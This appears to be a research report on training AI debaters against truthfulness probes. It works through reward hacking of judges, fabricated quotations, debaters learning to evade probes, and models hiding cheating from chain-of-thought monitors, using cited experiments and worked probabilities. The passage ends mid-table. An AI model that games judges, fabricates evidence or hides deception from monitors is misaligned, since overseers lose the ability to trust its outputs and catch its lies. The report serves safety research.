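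Subtracting the opponent's score doesn't by itself strengthen the incentive to score higher on the probe, even though the result looks like an arms race. Under the original formula, an extra 0.1 in probe score already raised Bob's reward by 0.05. But the subtraction does hide the race from the developer. When a model debates a copy of itself, the average reward across the two roles is always zero, even while both probe scores climb.

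The opposing debater adds to the pressure on the probe if the judge compares the two debaters' scores instead of holding each to a fixed threshold. A debater that only has to score above 0.5 gains nothing by going from 0.6 to 0.9. If the judge favours whichever debater scores higher, a debater at 0.6 has to raise its score once its opponent reaches 0.7.

Alice has to compete for the probe's score too. When Bob found the wording that scored 0.61 instead of 0.27, he went from 0.03 behind to 0.14 ahead, though Alice's speech hadn't changed. Even a perfect score of 1 would leave her very slightly behind, but any increase would reduce her loss. Training would therefore push her towards whatever the probe scores highly. She might leave out a true quotation because it scores badly, or turn an honest "probably" into a certainty if the probe tends to score hedged claims as lies. The judge would then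 learn less from her case, even though it would still be true.

### Why evading the probe isn't enough to win

The opposing debater might reduce the pressure on the probe because Bob also has to withstand Alice's replies. His misleading quotation about the cook might get an excellent probe score, but Alice can still read out the sentence he left out, and her reply works whatever his activations were.

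If a caught case always loses, a false case wins only when the probe misses it and the judge then prefers it to the opponent's reply:

chance of winning = (1 − detection rate) × chance of winning if unflagged

A good opponent makes an unflagged false case less likely to win, so a debater gains less by evading the probe. Suppose that flagged false cases always lose and unflagged ones win 25% of the time. Cutting the detection rate from 90% to 30% then raises a false case's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. With no opponent and a judge who accepts 80% of unflagged false cases, the same cut would raise it by 48 points.

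An opponent could remove the extra reward that let lies take over in the single-debater example. That could be enough to stop a debater from lying if it is free to argue honestly, but it would do less to deter Bob, who has no honest way to win.

### When the judge trusts the probe too much

A judge can also do worse with a probe than without one. In an invented example, a false case wins 25% of debates when there is no probe. The developer adds a probe that catches 90% of false cases, and training then lowers that rate to 30%. The judge has come to rely on the probe and more readily believes any speaker the probe hasn't flagged, so unflagged false cases win 60% of the time.

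| Situation | Detection rate | False case wins if unflagged | False case wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | 25% | 25% |
| Probe before training | 90% | 25% | 2.5% |
| After training, judge's trust unchanged | 30% | 25% | 17.5% |
| After training, judge more trusting | 30% | 60% | 42% |

In this example, the probe helps only if

detection rate > 1 − (win rate without a probe / win rate if unflagged)

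With the more trusting judge, the probe has to catch more than 1 − 0.25/0.60, or about 58%, of false cases. If the judge's trust hadn't changed, that threshold would be zero, and even a badly damaged probe would do no harm.

A rise to 60% is possible even with a sensible judge. Suppose the probe reads only one debater, and the judge would otherwise give that debater's answer a probability of 25%. The judge still believes the probe catches 90% of lies and never flags the truth. A lie would then be a tenth as likely to pass as a true statement, so if the debater passes, the odds on the answer should rise tenfold, from 1:3 to 10:3, or 77%. At the real detection rate of 30%, the probability should rise only to 32%.

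The mistake is easier to avoid when the probe reads both debaters. If it has flagged neither, and it works equally well on both, the readings don't help the judge tell which one is lying. The judge should then decide on the speeches alone, and the false case should go back to winning 25% of the time. But two clean readings could make the judge less careful.

False alarms also make the probe less useful. Suppose the probe flags 10% of truthful debaters, and a debater who is the only one flagged always loses. At a detection rate of 30%, the probe would be almost useless, because the false case would still win 23.5% of debates even if the judge's trust in unflagged speakers never changed.

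### Do judges check what they hear?

Some weak judges become less careful when they get help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, then chose whether to agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The team didn't train any of the models.

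The team compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the first model defending its answer. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points on three of the five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made almost no difference on the other two pairs.

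Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. In one of the pairs where debate didn't help, the judge did some checking of its own in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31% with a critic. *When does debate help a weak judge*, the team's write-up, describes a program that failed when its input was zero. The critic correctly pointed this out, but the judge drew up a table of checks, claiming that the program handled zero as a special case, and rejected the criticism.

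A probe reading seems even easier to accept without checking, since it gives no reasons. By analogy, a probe should help only if it detects lies better than the judge does and the judge keeps reading critically. Training debaters against the probe could undermine both conditions, since the probe may become less accurate while the judge relies on it more. But five pairs of models are a small sample, and the judges that checked less were also less capable in general.

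### Debaters trained on text alone

Early results on optimising debaters were encouraging. Khan and colleagues (2024) selected the arguments that a judge found most convincing, without training the debaters, and found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), then reported a similar benefit from training, which an earlier attempt had failed to show. Both teams assigned the sides, so half the debaters argued for a wrong answer, and both used questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from debaters supplying evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

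The clearest evidence about a judge under sustained optimisation comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained one model to play two roles on competition-style mathematics problems: a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The comparison runs had no critic.

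Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic's gain in peak accuracy is modest, but the stability matters more because a developer who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

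In the comparison runs, Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematics differs from problem to problem. If a frozen probe's weaknesses are equally general, a debater could fool it with the same trick in almost every debate.

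In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but the team thinks that debaters will manipulate the judge unless the rules restrain them. Even with the limits, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

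In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a more severe version of this in a smaller experiment, also on mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose during training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions because the critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then declared it wrong in the last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution and let the critic speak last. The training curves come from a single run of each version, on problems that Kenton and colleagues consider too easy for the model.

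When the solution is correct, the critic in these experiments is in much the same position as Bob, because it can win only by arguing against the truth. A probe might be most useful in this case, since a model that invents a quotation presumably represents it as false. But if the probe's score were part of the reward, training would also reward the critic for inventions that the probe passes. This is an inference, but the critics readily learned whatever won.

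If a developer trains only the solver, the critic can't learn to raise its own probe score, but it's unclear whether a fixed critic would still protect the judge. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's rating alone made the solver win more often but answer less accurately. Adding a critic largely prevented this, and selecting the most effective criticisms had no measurable further benefit. However, Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs with fixed critics, debate did no better than having no critic. Training can discover strategies that beat one particular critic, which selection may miss because it only chooses among solutions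 the model already produces. The selection experiment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a trained critic.

### Arguments that neither side can refute

An opponent discourages lying only if it can find the lie. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in *Debate update* (2020) and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Debate researchers call these obfuscated arguments. This report calls them hard-to-refute arguments to distinguish them from lies worded to get past a probe, since the error is hidden from the opponent but not necessarily from the probe.

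Suppose Bob presents a 100-step calculation, and Alice knows the conclusion is false. One step must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which, and the judge has time to check only one. If Alice picks a step at random, she exposes the error 1% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees a sound step and has no reason to doubt Bob. Distrusting all long arguments wouldn't help, because some true conclusions also need 100 steps.

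*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) changes the game so that the opponent doesn't have to find the error. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The prover is rewarded for predicting the estimator's mistakes. If the prover is lying and doesn't know where its own error is, the estimator can choose probabilities that leave the prover guessing no better than a coin toss, so lying earns almost no reward on average.

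The drawback is that an honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable. In a comment on the post, Barnes says this requirement seems to exclude proofs in which every step has to be right. Barnes also says the protocol shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious the original problem is. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried the protocol with reinforcement learning and language models, and they report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to fit the theory.

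### What UK AISI's safety case assumes

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote their safety case sketch with this protocol in mind. They argue that a system trained by debate, and that keeps training while in use, would be honest often enough to do research inside an AI company. Their argument covers only low-stakes settings, where serious harm would take many bad actions.

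It also relies on several unproven assumptions. Hard-to-refute arguments must not be a winning strategy, and true answers must usually have stable arguments or the protocol won't be very useful. The model must not engage in exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding high-reward strategies during training. The human judges also have to be reliable, though Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out over training.

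The sketch doesn't put a probe in the reward, and adding one would make some of these assumptions harder to defend. A probe's errors are systematic, so they won't average out. Exploration would also become riskier, because a debater that explores thoroughly is more likely to find the probe's blind spots. Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is bad.

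### Could a probe help where refutation fails?

How much a probe could help depends on what the lying debater knows. If Bob knows which step is wrong and Alice doesn't, a belief probe could point the judge to it. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving says this situation shouldn't arise if the two debaters are similar models and the second can see the first one's thoughts or context. This access is close to the inspection in Hubinger's protocol. Irving expects the guarantee to fail if the first debater is much stronger or a very different model, so a probe would be most useful in those cases.

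If Bob doesn't know which of the 100 steps is wrong, checking them one by one with a probe won't help. He can be about 99% confident in each, compared with nearly 100% in a sound argument, and no probe described so far comes close to detecting such a small difference. But if he knows that the conclusion is false, a probe might still detect his disbelief when he states it. If neither debater knows whether the conclusion is true, there is no disbelief to detect.

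Evading the probe would also help Bob most in these debates. If Alice can't refute his argument, his false case might win 90% of the time when the probe doesn't flag it, instead of 25%. Cutting the detection rate from 90% to 30% would then raise his chance of winning by 54 percentage points, compared with 15 when Alice can usually answer him.

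## Should internal signals be kept out of training altogether?

Developers probably don't need to keep every internal signal out of training, but they should keep out at least one reliable one. A truthfulness probe is a strong candidate, because it may be the only check on a debate that nobody can settle from the speeches. Those who want every internal signal kept out argue that training against a detector leaves developers unable to tell whether the training worked. Others reply that all training relies on imperfect measures, and that only experiments can show which ones stay reliable when used in training. A probe is harder to keep out of training in debate, because if the judge who sets the reward has seen its readings, the debaters still train against it even when its score is not in the reward formula.

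### The case for exclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) discusses training an AI against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", the internal signs that it has aims its developers would reject. Yudkowsky argues that such training partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He writes that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The debater with three kinds of argument showed both effects at β = 1. It lied less often, but the probe caught far fewer of the remaining lies.

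In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz made it a rule to keep internal signals out of training. A model produces a final output X by some method M, and the developer examines M with a technique T. He says developers should train on X but never on M or T, because they rely on T to detect misbehavior. In a debate, X is the speeches, M is the activations and T is the probe.

Keeping internal signals out of training resembles keeping a test set, a set of examples that a model never trains on so that its score on them stays informative. Supporters of exclusion want interpretability to be the test set for alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen defending this view. If a developer trains against bad behaviour and it disappears, the developer can still check further upstream, in the model's written reasoning and then in its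 internals. After training against the internals, the developer has nothing further upstream to check, and the bad behaviour may persist undetected.

The boundary between X and T is partly a convention, though. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* points out that developers also interpret a model when they read its words and judge whether it is doing wrong, and they train on such judgements all the time. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the view of John Wentworth, who opposes training even against detectors of bad outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His position is consistent, but it seems to rule out training by debate, which rewards speeches according to how they look to a judge. Anyone who trains debaters has already accepted optimising against one imperfect detector, the judge, and is deciding whether to add the probe as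 a second.

### Rejecting a model instead of training it

A developer can keep a detector out of training and still use it to reject finished models. MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that this use is safe and differs in kind from training against the detector.

In MacDermott's example, nine training ideas out of ten produce a misaligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but it is easy to evade, because every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of one that passes. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make the small change that lets a misaligned model pass, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. Suppose the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards any model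 that fails and starts again with another idea. Out of 100 models trained this way, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott compares this to wanting to give a million pounds to a French speaker and testing people by asking them to translate one sentence. The test works reasonably well on strangers in the street, but not if a poster announces the prize and the sentence, because the first person to walk past can look up the translation.

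The 10% is MacDermott's guess about how training would behave, while the 50% follows from the set-up, which is optimistic. If only 1% of models were aligned and they were only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass would raise the chance that a model is aligned to just 2%. A second test as good as the one in the main example would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Two probes trained on the same labelled lies probably wouldn't make independent mistakes.

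Rejecting models also costs money. Only 18 in 100 pass, so the developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that passes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, suggests that an organisation might abandon the approach after discarding several runs at $10 billion each. Discarding a debater fine-tuned from an existing model would cost much less.

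The reply also disputes that keeping the test out of training is always better. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1/9 before the test, and aligned models are 9 times as likely to pass, so a passing model has even odds of being aligned (1/9 × 9 = 1). Training on the test will usually shrink the ratio of pass rates, but it may also improve the odds before the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, up from 50%, even if the test no longer distinguished aligned models from misaligned ones. In experiments, training with a detector improved Prasad and colleagues' model but taught some of Cundy and Gleave's models to lie.

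### How retraining erodes the difference

MacDermott concedes that developers don't pick training ideas at random. They use what failed to choose what to try next, so the search can overfit to the test, though he says this is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting in training. Developers also rarely start again from scratch. When a debater fails the probe, they will be tempted to adjust the debater and test it again.

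Take 100 debaters, 10 honest and 90 dishonest, and a probe as accurate as MacDermott's test. After each test, the developer retrains the debaters that failed. Suppose each round of retraining lets a fifth of them pass next time, without making any more or less honest.

| Rounds of retraining | Honest debaters that pass | Dishonest debaters that pass | Chance that a passing debater is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
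| 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 25.2 | 27% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 38.2 | 20% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 63.5 | 13% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 81.3 | 11% |

The probe's score is never part of a reward here. Yet after ten rounds, passing the probe is little more informative than having no test, and the chance is approaching the 10% that MacDermott expects from training on the test directly.

Retraining might also make some debaters honest. To keep the chance near 50%, it would have to make about one debater honest for every one that stays dishonest but passes the probe. If the ratio were one to four, the chance would be about 26%. The developer can't learn this ratio from the probe, because both groups pass.

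*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* makes the same argument in terms of natural selection. It imagines a robot that measures human anger by the activity of one brain region and removes the angriest half of the population whenever the population grows too large. Over many generations, evolution would move anger to a region that the robot didn't watch. If the robot did this only once and evolution then stopped, the people who remained really would be calmer. The post would therefore allow training on internal signals once, at the end, with no training for capabilities afterwards. No experiment supports the analogy, and even a single phase of reinforcement learning selects among the model's outputs over thousands of updates.

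Discarding every failure and starting afresh avoids this selection, but a pass still becomes weaker evidence of honesty as failures accumulate. A comment on *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* explains that successive attempts aren't independent, since they come from the same people with the same understanding of the problem. Each failure should therefore lower the developer's estimate of how good the ideas are in general. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The chance that a random idea works is again 10%, and a debater that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being honest. But if ten debaters fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only a 19% chance of being honest, because the ten failures have made it about seven times as likely that none of the ideas work as that 20% do.

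### Does all training use proxies?

The best-known defence of using internals is *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Nanda argues that all training applies optimisation pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers accept this for outputs, disapprove of it for written reasoning and mostly don't attempt it with internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for drawing the lines there, and thinks the right place for them depends on facts that nobody has established. Some goals may also be easier to specify with internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is in training.

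Nanda is defending research on these methods, and says he doesn't know whether companies should use them on their most advanced models. He expects the results to depend on what else the model can do, since gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. If a model can do well only by breaking a probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If the model can also do well honestly, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning the honest solution. By this reasoning, a probe in the reward is a smaller risk with Alice than with Bob. Nanda also worries more about training that aims to make models safe than about training for ordinary skills, because safety training might damage the ability to detect deception in general. Training against a truthfulness probe aims to make models safe, so this worry applies to it.

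He also questions how much protection comes from keeping internal signals out of training, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. This is a fair objection to using interpretability as a held-out test of alignment, but it doesn't support training on a probe, because a weak detector would also make a poor reward.

The comments on Nanda's post include a comparison with reward models, which are close to linear probes on a language model's last layer. Developers have long trained against reward models without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model's score normally comes from its own activations, not those of the model being trained, so the comparison better supports training against a probe on a separate, frozen model than against one on the debater itself.

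In his reply to Nanda, Schoen also argues that AI companies put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they assume a useful method doesn't cause obfuscation until somebody proves that it does. For example, he says, OpenAI had to produce a whole paper to make the case against training on the chain of thought. Nanda answers that outside researchers could easily demonstrate obfuscation. He adds that other detectors might still work after linear probes had failed, and that he fears making a promising line of research taboo over untested assumptions.

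The two positions are compatible if Nanda's is about research and Schoen's is about use. For a probe-based judge, Schoen seems right about the burden of proof. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can check, so if training broke the probe, wrong verdicts could accumulate unnoticed. Leaving the probe out of training is a safer mistake, because the developer can estimate the lost accuracy on questions with known answers and add the probe later.

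Byrnes is closer to favoring exclusion than the title of his post suggests. He calls the argument of Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz "100% right" for language models, unless interpretability tools become good enough to detect every bad thought. He makes an exception for a system whose reward can't directly rewrite its beliefs. He models this system on compassion, in which merely believing that a distant friend is suffering makes a person feel bad. A reader suggested applying the reward's updates only to the weights responsible for a model's desires, but doubted whether a language model has such weights.

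As a compromise, developers could train on some internal signals and hold others back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends gathering a varied set of measures and dividing it between training and evaluation. A good score on a measure used in training is weak evidence of alignment, because a misaligned model would probably score well too. The held-back measures are useful only if they still work when the training measures fail, and Wong and colleagues' held-out judges largely didn't.

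*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also cites a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that predicts when such training does harm. They classify a reward on the model's reasoning as aligned with, orthogonal to or in conflict with the reward on its final output. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The framework may also apply to probes, though this is an inference. If it does, Alice's reward for truthfulness is aligned with her reward for winning, while Bob's two rewards conflict.

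### The precedent of the chain of thought

Developers have already faced this choice with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In 2025, in work that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that a monitor with access to this reasoning could be far better at catching cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to the model's actions. When OpenAI included the monitor's verdict in the reward, a small amount of training produced a more capable model that cheated no more than before. With further training, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought.

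The result may overstate the danger to a probe. A chain of thought is text, so a policy gradient acts on it more directly than on activations. Josh Levy has also pointed out that OpenAI's monitor couldn't see the model's actions, which made hiding the intent easier than solving the task honestly. But people can read a chain of thought and may notice when it turns evasive, whereas they wouldn't notice by eye that a probe had stopped working.

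Even when the monitor is kept out of the reward, training can teach a model to hide bad behaviour in its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this can happen when only outputs are rewarded, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the reasoning. The paper offers a mitigation for each problem, and together they improved both monitoring and task performance over ordinary training. A debater's private notes would face the same pressure from a judge who reads only the speeches. The debater's activations might too, in which case excluding the probe from training would reduce the pressure on the probe but not remove it.

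Companies have also broken their own rules by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that let the reward function see the chain of thought in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the chain of thought in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. At a rate of 8%, the chance of missing it in all 100 samples is about 1 in 4,000. At 0.01%, the same check would miss the error 99 times out of 100. Redwood doubts that these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's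 do. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend much on reading the chain of thought.

In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. But OpenAI disclosed accidents of its own in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, 2026). Some of the automated graders that help set rewards had seen the reasoning. The evidence left OpenAI less worried about these incidents, but it expects enough pressure on chains of thought would make them harder to monitor, and it still aims not to grade them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

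OpenAI also uses internal signals to monitor its models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), its monitoring combines activation classifiers with automated investigators that look for safety violations in real time. This doesn't imply that the classifiers affect any reward. OpenAI also publishes a set of tests that track how well monitors can read written reasoning from one model to the next.

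### May the judge see the probe?

A rule that only kept the probe's score out of the reward formula would not keep the probe out of a debater's training. Suppose that the reward in the debate about the ship's radio is the judge's verdict and nothing else. The judge is at 60% for Bob, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and then sees the probe's reading on Bob. The judge believes that the probe flags 90% of debaters who defend a false answer and 10% of those who defend a true one. By Bayes' rule, the odds on Bob's answer become

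1.5 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.17 if the probe flags him, or 14%

1.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 13.5 if it doesn't, or 93%

Getting past the probe is therefore worth 0.79 to Bob, even though the probe's score isn't in the formula. When the score was an explicit term with a weight of 0.5, raising it from 0.27 to 0.73 was worth 0.23. The weight would have to be about 1.7 to match the 0.79 that comes from the judge's reaction. A judge who reasons correctly and trusts the probe can give a debater a much stronger incentive to get past it than a developer who adds its score to the reward.

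The hidden route is also worse for honesty, because it gives Bob a strong incentive to evade the probe and none to tell the truth. With an explicit weight above about 1.3, he would do best to concede, because an honest concession earns a good probe score. When the probe affects only the verdict, conceding earns him almost nothing, while even a lie that the probe flags earns 0.14.

Mowshowitz quotes a joke about this kind of leak, in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that blocks gradients and Toad replies that there is "still selection pressure". In its 2025 work, OpenAI raised a milder version of the concern, that developers who fix only the loopholes a monitor finds may push a model towards the cheats it misses. OpenAI had no evidence that this had happened.

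In debate, the probe's readings could leak into training partially or after a delay. If the judge saw them in only 8% of training debates, the same share of episodes that were exposed for Mythos Preview, getting past the probe would still add about 0.06 to Bob's average reward. A judge model trained on verdicts informed by the probe might also learn what kinds of speech the probe flags, and keep penalizing them after the readings were removed. Training would then push the debaters to change their words, but not their activations.

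To test for leaks, Redwood suggests that the developer alter the chain of thought in some sampled episodes and check whether the reward changes. A debate version would give the judge the same speeches with different probe readings. If the verdict changes, the probe is part of the reward. The test would miss a judge that had learned to imitate the probe, because its verdicts would no longer depend on the readings it is given.

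None of the main positions was written with a probe-based judge in mind, so the table infers what each would allow.

| Position | May the judge see the probe while debaters train? | What else may the developer do with the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | No | Audit the debaters, knowing that every change made in response adds pressure |
| MacDermott | No | Test finished debaters and discard those that fail |
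| Nanda | Yes, in research | Find out which other detectors still work afterwards |
| Byrnes | No, for language models | Study systems whose reward can't rewrite their beliefs |
| *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* | Perhaps, if the developer holds back other measures | Use it for training or for evaluation, but not both |

Applying MacDermott's approach to debaters takes some care, because a belief probe would flag almost any debater assigned the wrong answer. The developer would have to test debaters in debates where they choose their own answers, or ask them about their conduct.

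Keeping the judge from seeing the probe during training also has a drawback. Bob's false speech earns 0.60 from a judge without the reading and 0.14 from a judge with it, so training without the reading may reinforce a lie that the probe would have caught. Early in training, while the probe still catches most lies, the informed judge gives the better signal. That advantage disappears if the debaters learn to evade the probe, and a developer who has no other check won't know when that happens. The safer default is to train with a judge who can't see the probe and keep the readings for debates whose verdicts are never used in training. Keeping those verdicts out takes care, because they can influence training through user feedback. OpenAI notes that when users can see a chain of thought, their feedback puts pressure on it. The probe would come under the same pressure if users rated an informed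 judge's verdicts and the developer trained the next debater on the ratings.

The opposing debater could also use internal signals. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that these signals might help developers get better arguments from debaters about why an action is bad. The developer could tell Alice which of Bob's statements set off the probe, and the judge would see only what she proved from the story. A false alarm would then do little harm, since she would find nothing to prove. Bob would still gain by evading the probe, but only when a tip would have led Alice to evidence she would otherwise have missed.

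## If a probe is used in training, how can the damage be limited and measured?

A developer can limit the damage by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the speeches, restricting the debater's exploration, and keeping other probes out of training. Even then, a debater can still find lies that the probe scores as honest whichever model processes them. The developer can catch those lies only by checking some debates against known answers, so a training run needs a supply of questions with known answers and a stopping rule set in advance.

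### A frozen reader

If the probe is applied to a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the speeches, the debater gets no reward for obfuscating its own activations, and representation drift during training doesn't affect the score. Obfuscated arguments can still fool the probe, because the copy's activations depend on the text the debater writes.

In a debate, the copy would also need the information the debater had. If it isn't given the story, it can't represent Bob's claim about the cook as false. Whether to give it Bob's private notes is a harder choice. If it doesn't get them, it may not represent that he worked out the truth and decided to hide it. But if it does, he could raise his score by writing reassuring notes, and training would reinforce that. The copy also never improves, so a debater that gets much better at the task might tell lies that the copy represents as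 true.

### Restricting the search

A strong KL penalty and off-policy training both make it harder for a debater to discover what the probe misses, and both were associated with less lying in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. But a KL penalty constrains the model only on the text for which the developer computes it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues computed the penalty on ordinary, harmless exchanges, and models still evaded a frozen probe, even with the penalty's weight, β, as high as 16. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that strong penalties are practical for the largest models, since developers of reasoning models use ever smaller values of β.

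Another drawback of off-policy training is that it may not make a debater much better at debating. A debater that learns from a fixed set of transcripts never sees how an opponent would answer its new arguments. The developer could collect fresh transcripts from the trained debater and train again, but each repetition brings back some of the exploration that off-policy training avoided.

Lowering the probe's threshold lets fewer lies through but also flags more honest speeches. Cundy and Gleave's detector would have to flag more than 100 in every 1,000 honest speeches, instead of 10, to catch over 99% of lies instead of 91%. If a careful judge reviews every flagged speech, the extra alarms only take up time. If the penalty is automatic, honest debaters learn to avoid whatever sets off the probe. Very low false alarm rates are also hard to verify, because a probe with a rate of 0.1% would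 probably raise no false alarms on 300 honest speeches.

### Checking that the argument makes sense

A debater can also satisfy a probe by writing nonsense or changing the subject. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by multiplying the probe's score by ratings for legibility and staying on topic. This way, a high probe score can't make up for a very low rating. A fluent speech with a probe score of 0.9 and an on-topic rating of 0.2 gets 0.18, whereas averaging the two would give 0.55.

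The models that Libon and colleagues trained to be harmless had no such check. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one of them explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. At the selected checkpoints, a large share of the responses to harmful prompts were garbled, particularly for one of the two models. The models still kept at least 95% of their original score on general benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at the benchmarks and the harmfulness score would have missed the garbled text. The models trained for honesty stayed coherent.

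A legibility check doesn't catch a clear, relevant lie. The model that rates legibility is another judge that a debater could learn to manipulate.

### Several probes in the reward

Using more than one probe in training should make it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any single probe. Wehner and Fritz compared one toxicity probe with ten, each trained on a separate set of 500 examples. When the probes chose the preference pairs, held-out probes had an AUROC after training of 0.994 with ten training probes and 0.938 with one. Toxicity was about the same in both cases (15% and 14%). When the probes' scores were part of the loss, ten did no better than one. They conclude that the extra probes are largely unnecessary if the developer can train new ones afterwards, though they ran each version only once.

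How a probe combines its token scores across a speech may matter more. Suppose one token in a hundred has a deception score of 0.9 and the others score 0.1. A probe that averages them gives the speech 0.108, so a debater can hide a lie in a long, otherwise honest speech. A max-pooling probe takes the highest score, 0.9, which padding doesn't lower. Wehner and Fritz point to concurrent work in which max-pooling and attention-based probes resisted evasion better than standard linear probes. Neither averaging nor max-pooling would catch a lie if all its tokens scored low.

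### When does a held-out probe help?

A held-out probe is useful only if it catches lies that the training probe misses. Suppose each probe catches 90% of lies before training, so the training probe misses 100 lies in 1,000. Training then teaches the debater to tell only lies of those kinds. The held-out probe's usefulness now depends on how many of those 100 it would catch. If each probe misses a share p of lies, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

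p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Lies in 1,000 that both probes miss | Of the 100 that the training probe misses, the held-out probe catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 90 |
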